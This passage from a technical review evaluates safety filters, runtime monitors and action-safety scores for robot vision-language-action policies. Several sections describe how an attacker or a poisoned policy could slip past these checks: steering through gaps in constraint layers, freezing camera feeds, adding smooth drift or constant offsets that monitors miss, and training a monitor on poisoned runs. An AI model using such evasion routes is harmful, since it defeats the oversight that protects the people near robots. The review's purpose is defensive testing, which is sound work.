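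Xu and colleagues point out that AEGIS made the policy worse at the longest tasks when it used the full action space. π0.5 completed 54.3% of Long episodes alone (about 217 of 400) and 46.3% with AEGIS (about 185 of 400). They took these figures from the original AEGIS results and did not repeat the measurement. With translation only, AEGIS instead raised success from 35.8% to 43.8%.

They attribute this to AEGIS being able to block a motion but not propose a better route. After each intervention, the policy has to find its own way back to the task, and a task with two parts may need several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that a detour can take the hand to places that were rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

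The results from English and colleagues fit this account, since their method lets the policy adapt to each correction and completed 76.8% of Long episodes. This evidence is weaker because their episodes may have had extra time.

Park and colleagues' experiments suggest that filtering doesn't always reduce success. With stationary obstacles, the policy completed slightly more Long episodes with the simple filter, which was given the exact position of one obstacle, than with no filter. With KNOWS, its completion rate was about 10 percentage points lower than with no filter. KNOWS treats almost every object as an obstacle, so it may block more of the motions that a long task requires.

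### Trials on physical arms

There is much less evidence from real robots. Hu and colleagues ran AEGIS on a Franka arm in two tasks and showed on video that it avoided obstacles the unfiltered policy hit. Agarwal used an SO-101 arm and moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 episodes without the constraint layer and 3 of 16 with it, but completed tasks also fell from 13 to 11. In 40 trials on another arm, Xu and colleagues' planning system avoided obstacles 82.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for π0.5.

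Another team put a projection layer around both a classical motion planner and a learned policy. The layer checks each command against eight limits, including joint range, speed and distance from an obstacle, and adjusts unsafe commands or stops the arm. It worked with both without retraining, but the learned policy ran only in simulation. On the physical arm, a low-cost Niryo NED3 Pro, a planner supplied all the commands.

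In those physical runs, a vision-language model classified anything in the arm's path as a person or an object, and the layer kept a wider distance from people. One version based the distance only on the latest classification. In one of its six runs, the camera software lost track of the obstacle for four control steps, leaving the layer without input, and the arm moved inside the obstacle's detected outline. This didn't happen in three runs with a version that widened the distance as the classification got older, but three runs are too few to show that the change helped.

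### What the trials show about tampering

Nobody altered the policy's commands in the SafeLIBERO trials, so the collision rates measure how well the layer protects against the policy's own errors. The layer also restricts forged commands, but these could cause more collisions because an attacker can choose commands that exploit gaps in the layer.

AEGIS guards only one obstacle, so an attacker could steer the hand into any other object on the table. Agarwal's layer leaves the elbow and upper arm uncovered, so an attacker could deliberately hit things with these parts, which the policy does only by accident. The benchmark wouldn't record some of this damage, because it checks only whether the designated obstacle moved.

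Two experiments come closer to testing tampering. The projection-layer team added random noise to commands in simulation, and the layer prevented all contact between the gripping point and the obstacle in the settings they tried. However, the noise was not chosen to cause harm.

Agarwal deliberately gave the layer a wrong obstacle position. A 2.5 cm shift preserved 92% of the layer's reduction in collisions and a 5 cm shift preserved 73%, which suggests the layer tolerates moderate errors in its input. But when Agarwal moved the obstacle itself by 5 cm and left the layer with the old position, only 28% of the reduction remained. An attacker who froze the camera feed while someone moved an object could produce a similar mismatch, and it could be larger than 5 cm.

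### The missing trial

A direct test would run the same scenes with and without the layer and tamper with the system at different points:

| What the tester changes | Example | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's output, before the layer | Steer the hand towards an obstacle | Whether protection from policy errors extends to hostile commands |
| The command, after the layer | Add a constant 5 cm/s in one direction | How much of the error the layer's next corrections remove |
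| The obstacle's estimated position | Shift it 5 cm in the most harmful direction | How much the layer depends on its cameras |
| The robot's reported position | Report the hand farther from the obstacle than it is | How much the layer depends on the joint sensors |

For the second row, the earlier formula −w/γ gives a prediction to test. A constant error of 5 cm/s and AEGIS's gain of 10 would leave the hand only 5 mm inside the keep-out zone. The high gain that makes AEGIS act late would reduce the intrusion here. However, the formula assumes continuous corrections, and a real controller makes them at intervals.

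The tester should try each change in a random version and a deliberately chosen version of the same size, since the gap between their results would show how misleading random tests are. The tester should record task success and any contact between any part of the arm and any object. About 1,300 episodes per condition would be enough to reliably detect a rise in the collision rate from 27% to 32% if the episodes were independent. SafeLIBERO provides 1,600, but episodes in the same scene tend to have similar outcomes.

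Much of the equipment for such trials already exists. *EAST* (2026) describes a method for testing learned policies by injecting faults in simulation, and applies it to two policies on six tasks. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026) describes a robot suitable for a physical test. It receives actions from a remote server in chunks of eight, and its own computer rejects any action that would leave a permitted box, go below a minimum height or exceed a step-size limit. A tester could alter the actions between the server and these checks to measure how far small, permitted changes can move the tool.

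The tester would also need a record that separates the layer's corrections from the tampering. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) shows this is feasible for a policy with explicit rules. Its log was detailed enough to reconstruct all 96,350 commands exactly and confirm 1,996 interventions by the rules. With a similar log for a constraint layer, the tester could recompute each command the layer should have sent and compare it with the one that reached the controller.

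## Trials of monitors that watch a policy's actions

Unlike a constraint layer, which acts only on hazards that a designer has expressed as limits, a runtime monitor can also raise an alarm for other problems, such as shaky motion or predictions that keep changing. Researchers have mostly tested monitors on a policy's own failures, checking whether alarms go off only in runs where the robot fails its task. Only one of the trials below altered the policy's actions, so most of the evidence on tampering is indirect.

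### Monitors that read only the actions

Gupta tested several monitors on three small policies in simulation. The monitors read only the numbers a policy outputs. VQ-BeT assembles its movements from a fixed set of learned codes, and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into an action chunk. Both had to push a T-shaped block onto a target. ACT, which predicts chunks of continuous actions, had to transfer a cube using a two-armed robot with 14 joints.

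For each episode, Gupta measured how often the motion reversed direction, how large its jerk was and how often it exceeded a speed limit. The table gives each measure's AUC for separating failed from successful episodes.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

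The study covers 450 episodes, but these figures come from subsets of 100, 100 and 50. Gupta attributes the result in the first row to failing policies often moving the robot back and forth without making progress. The number of speed-limit violations is a poor predictor of failure because many failures consist of wrong movements at ordinary speeds. With Diffusion Policy, successful episodes contained larger movements and broke the speed limit slightly more often than failed ones, which put the AUC below 0.5. A speed limit can still prevent dangerous motion.

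Jerk worked well for VQ-BeT, whose output jumps from one code to another, and badly for Diffusion Policy, which smooths such jumps away. Gupta concludes that the right monitor depends on how a policy generates its actions. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) tested a similar measure, the instability of the acceleration. However, its AUC was 0.88 on π0, which refines noise into actions as Diffusion Policy does, and 0.51 on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. Engineers therefore probably need to test a measure on the policy they intend to monitor, because the type of policy isn't a reliable guide.

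Gupta scored whole episodes after they had ended. A robot that misses its target may keep reversing direction until time runs out, and all those reversals count towards the score. The AUC therefore doesn't show whether an alarm would have come in time to help.

It also doesn't show whether the measure would detect tampering. If someone added 1 mm in the same direction to every action, the motion would gain few reversals and could even lose some, because the offset would cancel small movements in the opposite direction.

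Gupta also enforced the speed and position limits during operation. The success rate fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these changes is statistically significant, but ACT had only 50 episodes in each condition, so its success rate would have had to fall by about 20 points or more for the change to be significant.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

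A monitor needs a threshold above which its score raises an alarm. Many of the studies in this section set it by conformal calibration, which requires no examples of failure. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Record n successful runs, separate from the monitor's training data.
2. Find the monitor's highest score in each run.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
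4. Set the threshold to the k-th smallest of the n scores.
5. In a new run, raise an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

With 50 runs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 49. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions as the old ones is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or 3.9%.

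With 10 calibration runs, k would be 11, which is more than the number of scores. Setting the threshold at the highest score would guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. Two of the studies below had 10 calibration runs for each real-robot task.

The guarantee applies to each run, so it doesn't directly satisfy an alarm budget. A robot that repeats a 15-second task without a break completes 240 runs an hour, so a 5% rate would allow 12 false alarms in that time.

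Gupta used the same method to set limits on the actions themselves. The target was 95% coverage, and the limits covered 97.9% of the held-out test data. They were also 25% tighter than limits from a rule of thumb based on four standard deviations. If coverage was measured per action, a policy that issues 20 actions a second would break a limit about 25 times a minute in normal operation.

Conformal calibration gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor will miss. Its limit on false alarms can also fail if the lighting, the objects or the robot changes after calibration.

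### Comparing successive predictions

A policy that predicts actions in chunks often predicts the same moment twice. Suppose it predicts 16 actions, the robot executes 8, and the policy then predicts another 16. The last 8 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the old chunk would take the robot left of an obstacle and the new one would take it right, something may be wrong.

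Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a doctoral dissertation, builds a monitor called Sentinel on this idea. Two correct predictions can differ by chance, because many policies start from random noise. Sentinel therefore samples many chunks each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old set and the new set over the shared moments. It adds up these distances during the run:

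ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

An alarm follows if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

This test misses a robot that stands still or steadily does the wrong thing, because its predictions agree with one another. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress, giving it a video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit. GPT-4o, the model Agia used, took 14 seconds on average to respond. That is too slow to catch a sudden lunge but may be fast enough to catch a robot that has stalled.

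In a simulation where two mobile robots closed a box, the consistency test caught 99% of failures, most of which involved erratic motion, and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. In tests where the robots mainly failed to make progress, it caught only 44%, but the test and the vision-language model together caught 93%. Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair into place. Sentinel detected all 10 failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised a false alarm in one of 10 successful runs.

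The consistency test has done worse on some larger policies. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures of VLAs, reports AUCs of 0.83 to 0.85 for the test on one version of π0 but only 0.47 to 0.48 on another. It used 10 samples per step, whereas the original method used 256, which may partly explain the worse results. More samples would slow the policy further, since generating 10 chunks instead of one already made π0 take about 1.5 times as long.

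A consistency test is also poorly suited to detecting a constant offset. If someone adds 2 cm to every target position the monitor receives, the old and new predictions for each moment both move by 2 cm, so the distance between them stays the same.

### Combining unfamiliar images with uncertain actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if two signs of trouble occur together.

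One sign is an unfamiliar observation. To detect this, FIPER trains a neural network on observations from successful runs to reproduce the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network matches that output closely on similar observations and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between the two outputs measures how unusual an observation is.

The other sign is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples many action chunks and estimates their entropy, a measure of how widely they are scattered. Entropy is more useful than variance because variance is high both when the chunks go in all directions and when half go left around an obstacle and half go right. Entropy is high in the first case but fairly low in the second, where the chunks form two tight groups. FIPER adds up each score over a short window, so a single strange image doesn't set off an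 alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which they changed the size, shape or position of objects to provoke failures. The results depended heavily on how they combined the signs and set the thresholds:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught (%) | Successful runs with a false alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs, threshold set separately for each moment | 91 | 35 |
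| Both signs, conformal threshold for the whole run | 72 | 16 |
| Either sign, threshold set separately for each moment | 100 | 95 |

The first row shows the version that best combined accuracy with early warning. On average, it raised the alarm 30% of the way through the maximum episode length, but its threshold doesn't have the conformal guarantee. The threshold in the second row does, and the researchers set it for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The actual rate was 16%, probably because the tests included unfamiliar scenes in which the policy still succeeded.

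Römer and colleagues also criticise scores that add up over the whole run, such as Sentinel's. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals are higher even if nothing unusual happens at any moment. Such a score can separate failed runs from successful ones well at the end without giving an early warning.

### Reading the policy's internal features

A VLA computes thousands of internal numbers, or features, before it outputs an action. *SAFE* found that when a VLA was failing, its features tended to move into the same region, even on different tasks. A small neural network, trained on features from successful and failed runs, scores how likely the current run is to fail. On tasks missing from its training data, the best version had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The network adds less than 1 ms per prediction because the VLA has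 already computed the features.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use features to estimate how much of the task remains. Their probe is a weighted sum of the features, fitted only to successful demonstrations. At time t, the monitor compares the probe's estimate p with the share that should remain if the run takes the average time T:

s = p − (1 − t/T)

If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. A high enough score raises an alarm.

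In 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures, the probe had an AUC of 0.91 and *SAFE*'s network had 0.93. Neither gave much early warning. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, the probe caught 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end, while *SAFE*'s network caught 8% and 77%.

Part of the probe's AUC may come from elapsed time. Once a run has lasted longer than average, the expected share is below zero, and the score keeps rising even if the estimate stays the same. A plain timer would also flag runs that take too long, but the researchers didn't compare the probe with one. That comparison would show how much the features add.

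On a real Franka arm, the probe's AUC for individual moments was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. The paper gives an average of 0.78 over six tasks, but the six published figures average 0.72. Most of the other monitors did worse on the real arm than in simulation. The AUC of one of FIPER's two scores fell from 0.85 to 0.61, and the other's fell from 0.79 to 0.57. Sentinel's consistency test did poorly in both settings, with an AUC of 0.44 in simulation and 0.45 on the arm. The test set contained only 20 runs per task, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

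Lyu and colleagues measure how far a policy's internal state z lies from its average μ in normal operation:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary. Dividing by this variation makes a change of a given size count for more in a feature that is usually steady. The SentryVLA system pauses the robot if d exceeds a threshold.

It also scores individual actions. The policy generates 10 possible chunks, a trained model predicts an upper bound on how far each differs from what a human demonstrator would have done, and the robot executes the start of the chunk with the lowest bound. In simulation, this raised π0's success rate from 56% to 73%. Picking one of the 10 chunks at random gave only 57% and averaging them gave 66%, so the gain came from the trained model's ranking and not simply from generating more chunks.

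SentryVLA's ability to detect failures varied widely. On unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, the two scores together had an AUC of 0.97 in one group but only 0.58, 0.60 and 0.74 in the other three. In the same tests, *SAFE*'s network ranged from 0.51 to 0.93.

Lyu and colleagues then had a real UR5 arm work at the edge of its reach. Without SentryVLA, the arm's built-in protection stopped it in all 20 trials. With SentryVLA, the built-in protection stopped the arm in four trials, and the monitor halted it first in the other 16. This is good evidence that the monitor can act early enough on a physical arm. The trials don't show how often it would halt a safe run, because they all involved the same hazard.

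### Accurate scores with frequent warnings

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested how a good AUC translates into actual warnings. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17% on five simulated tasks. They trained a probe on features from one layer of the model to recognise the last steps before a failure.

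Within failed runs, the probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.972. A measure based on how much the actions changed when the image moved slightly had an AUC of 0.496, no better than chance. When the researchers shifted the image instead of covering it, the probe's AUC fell to 0.689.

They then set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in runs with a normal image. The probe still issued an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43% of its runs even with a normal image. But an operator who received several warnings in almost every run would probably start to ignore them.

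The test was also easier than real use. The researchers chose the threshold using the same runs in which they counted the warnings. The probe's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar situations. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the high AUC as separation after the fact and don't claim that the probe can predict failures in new runs.

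### Checking actions against images and measured motion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor, *ActFovea*, against changes to the actions themselves. It checks a form of physical consistency by testing whether the camera images, measured joint positions and actions fit together. *PATCH* (2026) describes a related monitor that focuses on the part of the image that the current action chunk will cross.

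ActFovea calculates a risk score in these steps:

1. Use the joint positions and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in each camera image and how it should move.
2. Estimate the gripper's actual position in the image by matching small patches and tracking motion.
3. Score how well the predicted and actual positions and movements agree.
4. Score whether the images are fresh and whether the measured joint motion fits the actions.
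5. Combine these scores into a weighted average between 0 and 1, and subtract it from 1 to get the current risk r.
6. Smooth the result over time.

The last step uses

R = β r̄ + (1 − β) r + penalties

where r̄ is a running average of the risk, β is a fixed weight, and the penalties cover problems such as a missing camera or a delayed image. ActFovea keeps R between 0 and 1. Fixed rules then use the evidence to decide what kind of problem is present. For example, if the motion disagrees with the actions but the images are fresh, the rules indicate drift in the actions.

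Before the robot executes each new action chunk, a second check scores the chunk's direction, size and smoothness. It also scores three signs of drift: how much of the movement is sideways, whether the end point lies in an unexpected direction, and how strongly the path curves.

Depending on the results, ActFovea can respond in several ways:

- let the chunk run normally
- make the movements smaller
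- execute fewer actions before the policy gets a new image
- replace a damaged or delayed image with a corrected one and ask the policy for another chunk
- hold the arm still, or end the run in a safe stop

The risk score and the chunk check can each scale down the movement and shorten the chunk. ActFovea multiplies their scale factors and uses the shorter of the two chunk lengths. If the scale factors are 80% and 50%, a 10 mm movement becomes 4 mm.

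### What happened when the actions drifted

Yu and colleagues ran π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 episodes each, and added a smooth drift to its action chunks. Smooth deviations within a robot's kinematic limits can escape filters that respond only to abrupt or excessive motion. The researchers compared ActFovea with two simpler defences:

| Defence | Success without drift (%) | Success with drift (%) |
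|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 83.1 |
| Clip and smooth the actions | 82.2 | 70.4 |
| Always execute fewer actions per chunk | 91.7 | 89.9 |
| ActFovea | 93.8 | 90.1 |

ActFovea recovered most of the success lost to drift, but so did always executing fewer actions, which requires no detection. Their success rates, 89.9% and 90.1%, differ by four episodes in 2,000, which could easily be due to chance. Clipping and smoothing lowered success even without drift, presumably because it distorted correct movements.

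Shorter chunks help because the policy gets a new image sooner and can correct the drift before it builds up, but they require more frequent computation. In the UR10e test described earlier, the arm stood still while it waited for each chunk, so executing 5 actions at a time instead of 25 would have meant five times as many pauses.

The chunk check was essential to ActFovea's result. Without it, success under drift was 81.9%, slightly lower than with no defence.

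ActFovea had a clearer advantage against problems with the images, where shorter chunks don't help because the new images the policy receives are also wrong. When the images lagged three frames behind the robot, success was 76.2% with no defence, 70.7% with shorter chunks and 86.0% with ActFovea. When a pattern covered part of each image, the success rates were 49.3%, 32.4% and 90.3%, respectively.

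The researchers also froze the images completely. ActFovea ended all 2,000 episodes in a safe stop, after about two more small movements. Without the safe stop, the robot continued for an average of 259 actions after the monitor detected the problem. Stopping is a sensible response for an arm at a table, but the researchers don't claim it guarantees the arm won't hit anything.

The researchers added the drift before the actions reached ActFovea, and the study excludes changes made later in the command path. The results therefore support using ActFovea against a fault or an intruder between the policy and the monitor. They don't cover an intruder on the network between the monitor and the controller, or an altered setting in a motor drive. ActFovea might detect some of these changes because it compares the actions with the measured motion, but confirming this would need a separate test.

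The chunk check also ignores the gripper, so a chunk would pass unchanged if a rounding fault turned "open" into "closed", as in SmolVLA. The drift in the study followed fixed patterns for each type of task, whereas an attacker who knew how ActFovea scores a chunk could look for a deviation that scores well.

### Comparing the monitors

For each monitor, the table shows the test that is most informative about false alarms or timing. Only the figures for SAFE and the progress probe are directly comparable, because they come from the same simulated runs.

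| Monitor | Inputs | Delay or detection over time | What the researchers injected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | Actions | Scored after the episode | Nothing | Not measured at a threshold |
| Sentinel, real chair task | Sampled actions, video | 9.6 seconds on average | Unfamiliar chair positions | 1 of 10 successful runs |
| FIPER | Observation features, sampled actions | 30% of the maximum episode length | Changed objects and positions | 35% of successful runs |
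| SAFE | Internal features | 8% of failures caught by halfway, 77% by the end | Nothing | Fixed at 5% of successful runs |
| Progress probe | Internal features | 19% of failures caught by halfway, 64% by the end | Nothing | Fixed at 5% of successful runs |
| SentryVLA, real arm | Internal features | Halted 16 of 20 runs before a protective stop | Work at the edge of the arm's reach | No hazard-free runs in this test |
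| OpenVLA probe | Internal features | Trained to flag the last steps before a failure | A covered image | 3.32 warnings per run with a normal image |
| ActFovea | Actions, images, joint positions | Checks each chunk before it runs | Action drift and faulty images | No loss of success in undisturbed runs |

A monitor that reads a policy's internal features reads them before the policy outputs an action. If someone changes the action afterwards, the features can reflect the change only indirectly, once the arm has moved to the wrong place and the policy has received a new image. Even then, the monitor may not react if the policy treats the new position as an ordinary starting point.

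Checks that need only actions, such as counting reversals, could run close to the motors. Running SAFE or the progress probe there would be harder, because the system would have to send their input features with each command and protect those from tampering too.

These trials also do not show how the monitors would respond to a poisoned policy. A policy that has learned a wrong movement from its training data may generate that movement smoothly and consistently, with little uncertainty, so monitors that respond to reversals, disagreement or high entropy could miss it. A monitor trained on the features of successful runs might flag the movement as unusual. But if the owner recorded those runs with the poisoned policy and the trigger happened to be present, the monitor could learn to classify the movement as normal.

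## The problem of scoring the safety of a continuous action

Most monitors described above look for signs that a policy is failing. A more direct check would give every action a safety score and block the ones that score too low. Companies already filter chatbot replies this way before users see them. Researchers have proposed several such scores for robot actions, but each leaves out something that affects whether an action is safe.

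### Why text filters don't carry over

A text filter works reasonably well because a sentence contains most of what someone needs to judge it. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous in almost any conversation. A motor command contains much less. Suppose a robot arm is holding a knife, and the policy issues

[0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, +1]

Under the robosuite scaling, this command moves the knife 5 cm straight down with the gripper closed. That motion cuts a slice if the knife is over an apple, but causes a serious injury if it is over a hand. If the command consisted of joint velocities, the numbers alone wouldn't even show that the knife moves down, because that depends on the arm's posture.

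A score computed only from the action's numbers must be the same for both strokes. If a test set contained every action twice, once in a safe scene and once in a dangerous one, any such score would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

The safety of an action depends on the instruction as well as the scene. Cutting the apple is wrong if the user asked the robot to wash it. Safety also depends on the rest of the sequence. Suppose the hand is 2 cm below the blade, and the policy splits a 5 cm stroke into 50 movements of 1 mm. At 20 movements a second, the blade moves at 2 cm/s and the arm can stop almost at once, so a check could wait until about the 19th movement. If the arm makes the whole stroke in one 50 ms action, the blade moves at 1 m/s. With braking of 1 m/s², it would need 50 cm to stop, so the check has to block the stroke before it starts.

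Robots also leave less room for late corrections. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that a content filter can't undo a physical action, and that a correct decision can be useless if it takes too long.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the chief executive of STATE16, stresses that a policy's confidence in an action is a poor substitute for a safety score. A policy trained on cutting demonstrations may be very confident about a stroke because it resembles the demonstrations, even if the camera can't see whether a hand is in the way.

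### Scores based on distance

The barrier condition from the section on constraint layers can be turned into a score by calculating how much room a command leaves:

score = ḣ + γh

Suppose the blade is 7 cm from the hand and the gain γ is 2 per second. Moving towards the hand at 0.10 m/s scores −0.10 + 0.14 = 0.04 m/s, so the blade could go 0.04 m/s faster before breaking the condition. Moving at 0.25 m/s scores −0.11 m/s, which breaks it.

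A score in m/s is easy to interpret, but the software has to locate the hand and recognize it as a hand. It also has to leave the apple out of h, or the robot could never cut it. The hardest part of the judgement therefore falls to the software that identifies the objects. The score also doesn't reflect how bad a collision would be, since a margin of 0.04 m/s counts the same near a hand as near a cushion.

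Or's review describes a more cautious version for uncertain positions. It gives each rule k a number c_k that is zero or negative when the robot obeys the rule, and takes the worst value over all the states s that the robot might be in:

q(a) = max over s and k of c_k(a, s)

The robot may act only if q is zero or less. In the review's example, a warehouse robot drives at 1.2 m/s, reacts after 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a 20 cm safety margin, it needs

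1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

If something blocks the camera's view beyond 0.8 m, the check should reject the command, even though the aisle may well be clear.

### The worst future margin

Reachability analysis scores an action by the situation it leads to. Let ℓ(s) be the margin in state s, such as the distance to the hand. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from now on if it does its best to avoid the hazard:

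V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows action a. An action's score is the value of the state it leads to.

If the blade is 7 cm from the hand and moving towards it at 0.40 m/s, and the arm can brake at 1 m/s², the blade needs 8 cm to stop, so the value is 7 − 8 = −1 cm. The score is therefore in centimetres and, unlike a plain distance, accounts for braking.

The safety value assumes that the robot will take the safest available action at every later step, but the policy may choose other actions. A positive value therefore means only that the robot can still avoid failure, so the system needs a backup controller that takes over before the value reaches zero.

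Exact calculation is feasible only for simple systems. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, and a table with 100 steps for each of these 14 numbers would have 10²⁸ entries. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to the robot's actions. The world model compresses each camera image to 544 numbers, and a trained classifier marks which compressed states are failures. The classifier can cover failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as a spill.

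But the result is no longer in centimetres, and a positive value does not establish safety if the approximation is wrong. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user can define a failure at run time by supplying an image of it, and the system avoids states that look similar enough. If the image shows a blade touching a bare hand, the system might fail to keep the blade away from a gloved one.

### Rules about a whole motion

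Engineers can write rules about a whole motion in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Each rule has a robustness, which measures how far the motion is from breaking it. For "always keep the blade at least 5 cm from the hand", the robustness is

ρ = min over t of (dₜ − 5 cm)

If the predicted distances are 12, 8, 6 and 9 cm, the robustness is 1 cm. An "eventually" rule uses the maximum instead. If the blade must at some point come within 1 cm of the apple, and its closest approach is 0.4 cm, the robustness is 0.6 cm. The robustness of both rules together is the smaller of the two values, 0.6 cm.

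Combining rules this way makes sense only if their units are comparable. If one rule has 1 cm to spare and another has 3 newtons, the distance is the smaller number, but recording it as 10 mm makes the force smaller. The robustness is also only as accurate as the predicted path, and predicting the path takes much longer than applying the formula.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, describe a score that adds the robustness of the predicted motion to the policy's own preference:

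S(a) = log π(a) + λρ

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gives action a, and λ sets how much weight safety gets. Suppose action A has a probability of 60% and a robustness of 1 cm, while action B has a probability of 20% and a robustness of 5 cm. A scores higher if λ is below about 0.27 per centimetre, and B scores higher if λ is above that. The formula doesn't determine the right λ, so a person has to decide how much likelihood to give up for each extra centimetre of robustness.

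The paper's main objection to this score is that a safe next move can lead to a dead end. A robot might avoid every obstacle on its way into a corner that its policy can't get it out of. The ideal score therefore adds a term. In its simplest form, this term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy will then finish the task safely. If that probability is zero, the score is minus infinity.

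VICS-G approximates this probability because calculating it exactly is impractical on a running robot. It compares alternative actions only when an alarm signals a possible problem. In six simulated settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the unmodified policy's.

In one episode selected as an illustration, a robot had to find an apple. The unmodified policy failed with a safety cost of 23. The robustness score ended the episode early with a cost of 3, and VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11. Ranking the methods by cost alone would favor the robustness score, even though its robot never reached the apple.

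The estimated probability of a safe finish is also valid only if the same policy stays in control. If an intruder alters later commands, the estimate no longer applies.

### Costs learned in training

Another option is to make the policy itself avoid unsafe actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns from the results. Each step can earn a reward r for progress and a cost c for unsafe events. In its standard form, the training problem is

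maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

where E is the average over many runs, b is the permitted cost, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later events count for less. On long tasks in which a mobile robot moves around and handles objects, this reduced the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose by 3.85%.

The same approach can score a single action by the expected future cost after taking it. This score is a weighted count of violations and doesn't show how they are distributed. For example, a score of 0.2 could mean a one-in-five chance of one collision or a one-in-fifty chance of ten. Knocking over a cup and hitting a person also count equally unless the designer assigns them different costs.

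*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises SafeVLA for limiting only the average cost, which still allows individual runs to go badly. ShieldVLA instead learns a reachability value and uses it to control training. Its cost labels come from a vision-language model that rates images against written criteria, and it corrects these noisy ratings using the outcomes of whole episodes. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy on futures that a world model predicts, so the robot can learn from collisions without causing real ones.

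These methods change the policy before the robot runs, so they add no delay during operation, but they offer no protection if someone alters a command after the policy issues it.

### A verifier that scores each chunk

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo et al., 2026) trains a separate network to score each action chunk before the robot executes it. The network receives the instruction, the camera image, the robot's state and a chunk of five actions.

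It would be too expensive for people to label enough chunks, so the researchers use a critic, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given situation. The label starts from the chunk's advantage:

A = rewards during the chunk + γ⁵ V(after) − V(before)

Here, V is the critic's prediction, not the reachability value. The advantage is positive if the chunk leaves the robot in a better state than expected. If the robot collides with something or drops an object during the chunk, V(after) counts as zero.

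Some mistakes cause a failure only later, so chunks shortly before a failure get a penalty of

e^(−n/3)

where n is the number of steps between the end of the chunk and the failure. The penalty is 1 if the chunk ends at the failure, 0.37 three steps earlier and only 0.04 ten steps earlier. At 20 steps a second, ten steps is half a second, so most of the blame falls on the last moments. If a slow drift caused the failure, the early part of the drift would get almost none.

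The researchers then rescale the results for each task and label a chunk valid if it is no more than 0.21 standard deviations below that task's average. A chunk's label therefore depends on how it compares with others from the same task, not on a fixed level of danger. If the robot often passed close to a person during a task without touching them, another close pass would look normal.

On test data, the verifier rejected 98% of invalid chunks and 4.9% of valid ones. These figures and the published precision of 72% imply that about 11% of the test chunks were invalid, although the paper gives 20%. Only about 5% of chunks were invalid in the data as collected, and at that rate roughly half of the chunks the verifier rejected would be valid.

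Such mistakes matter less here than they would for an alarm, because the policy just generates another chunk. In simulated LIBERO tasks, with 10,000 episodes in each of four groups, the average success rate rose from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several chunks produced no consistent gain, so the score contains useful information. But these results measure task success, not how many collisions the verifier prevented.

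The check took an average of 183.9 ms per chunk. Five actions at 20 per second last 250 ms, so the check alone would use about three quarters of that time. With the extra chunks included, the average computing time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 ms.

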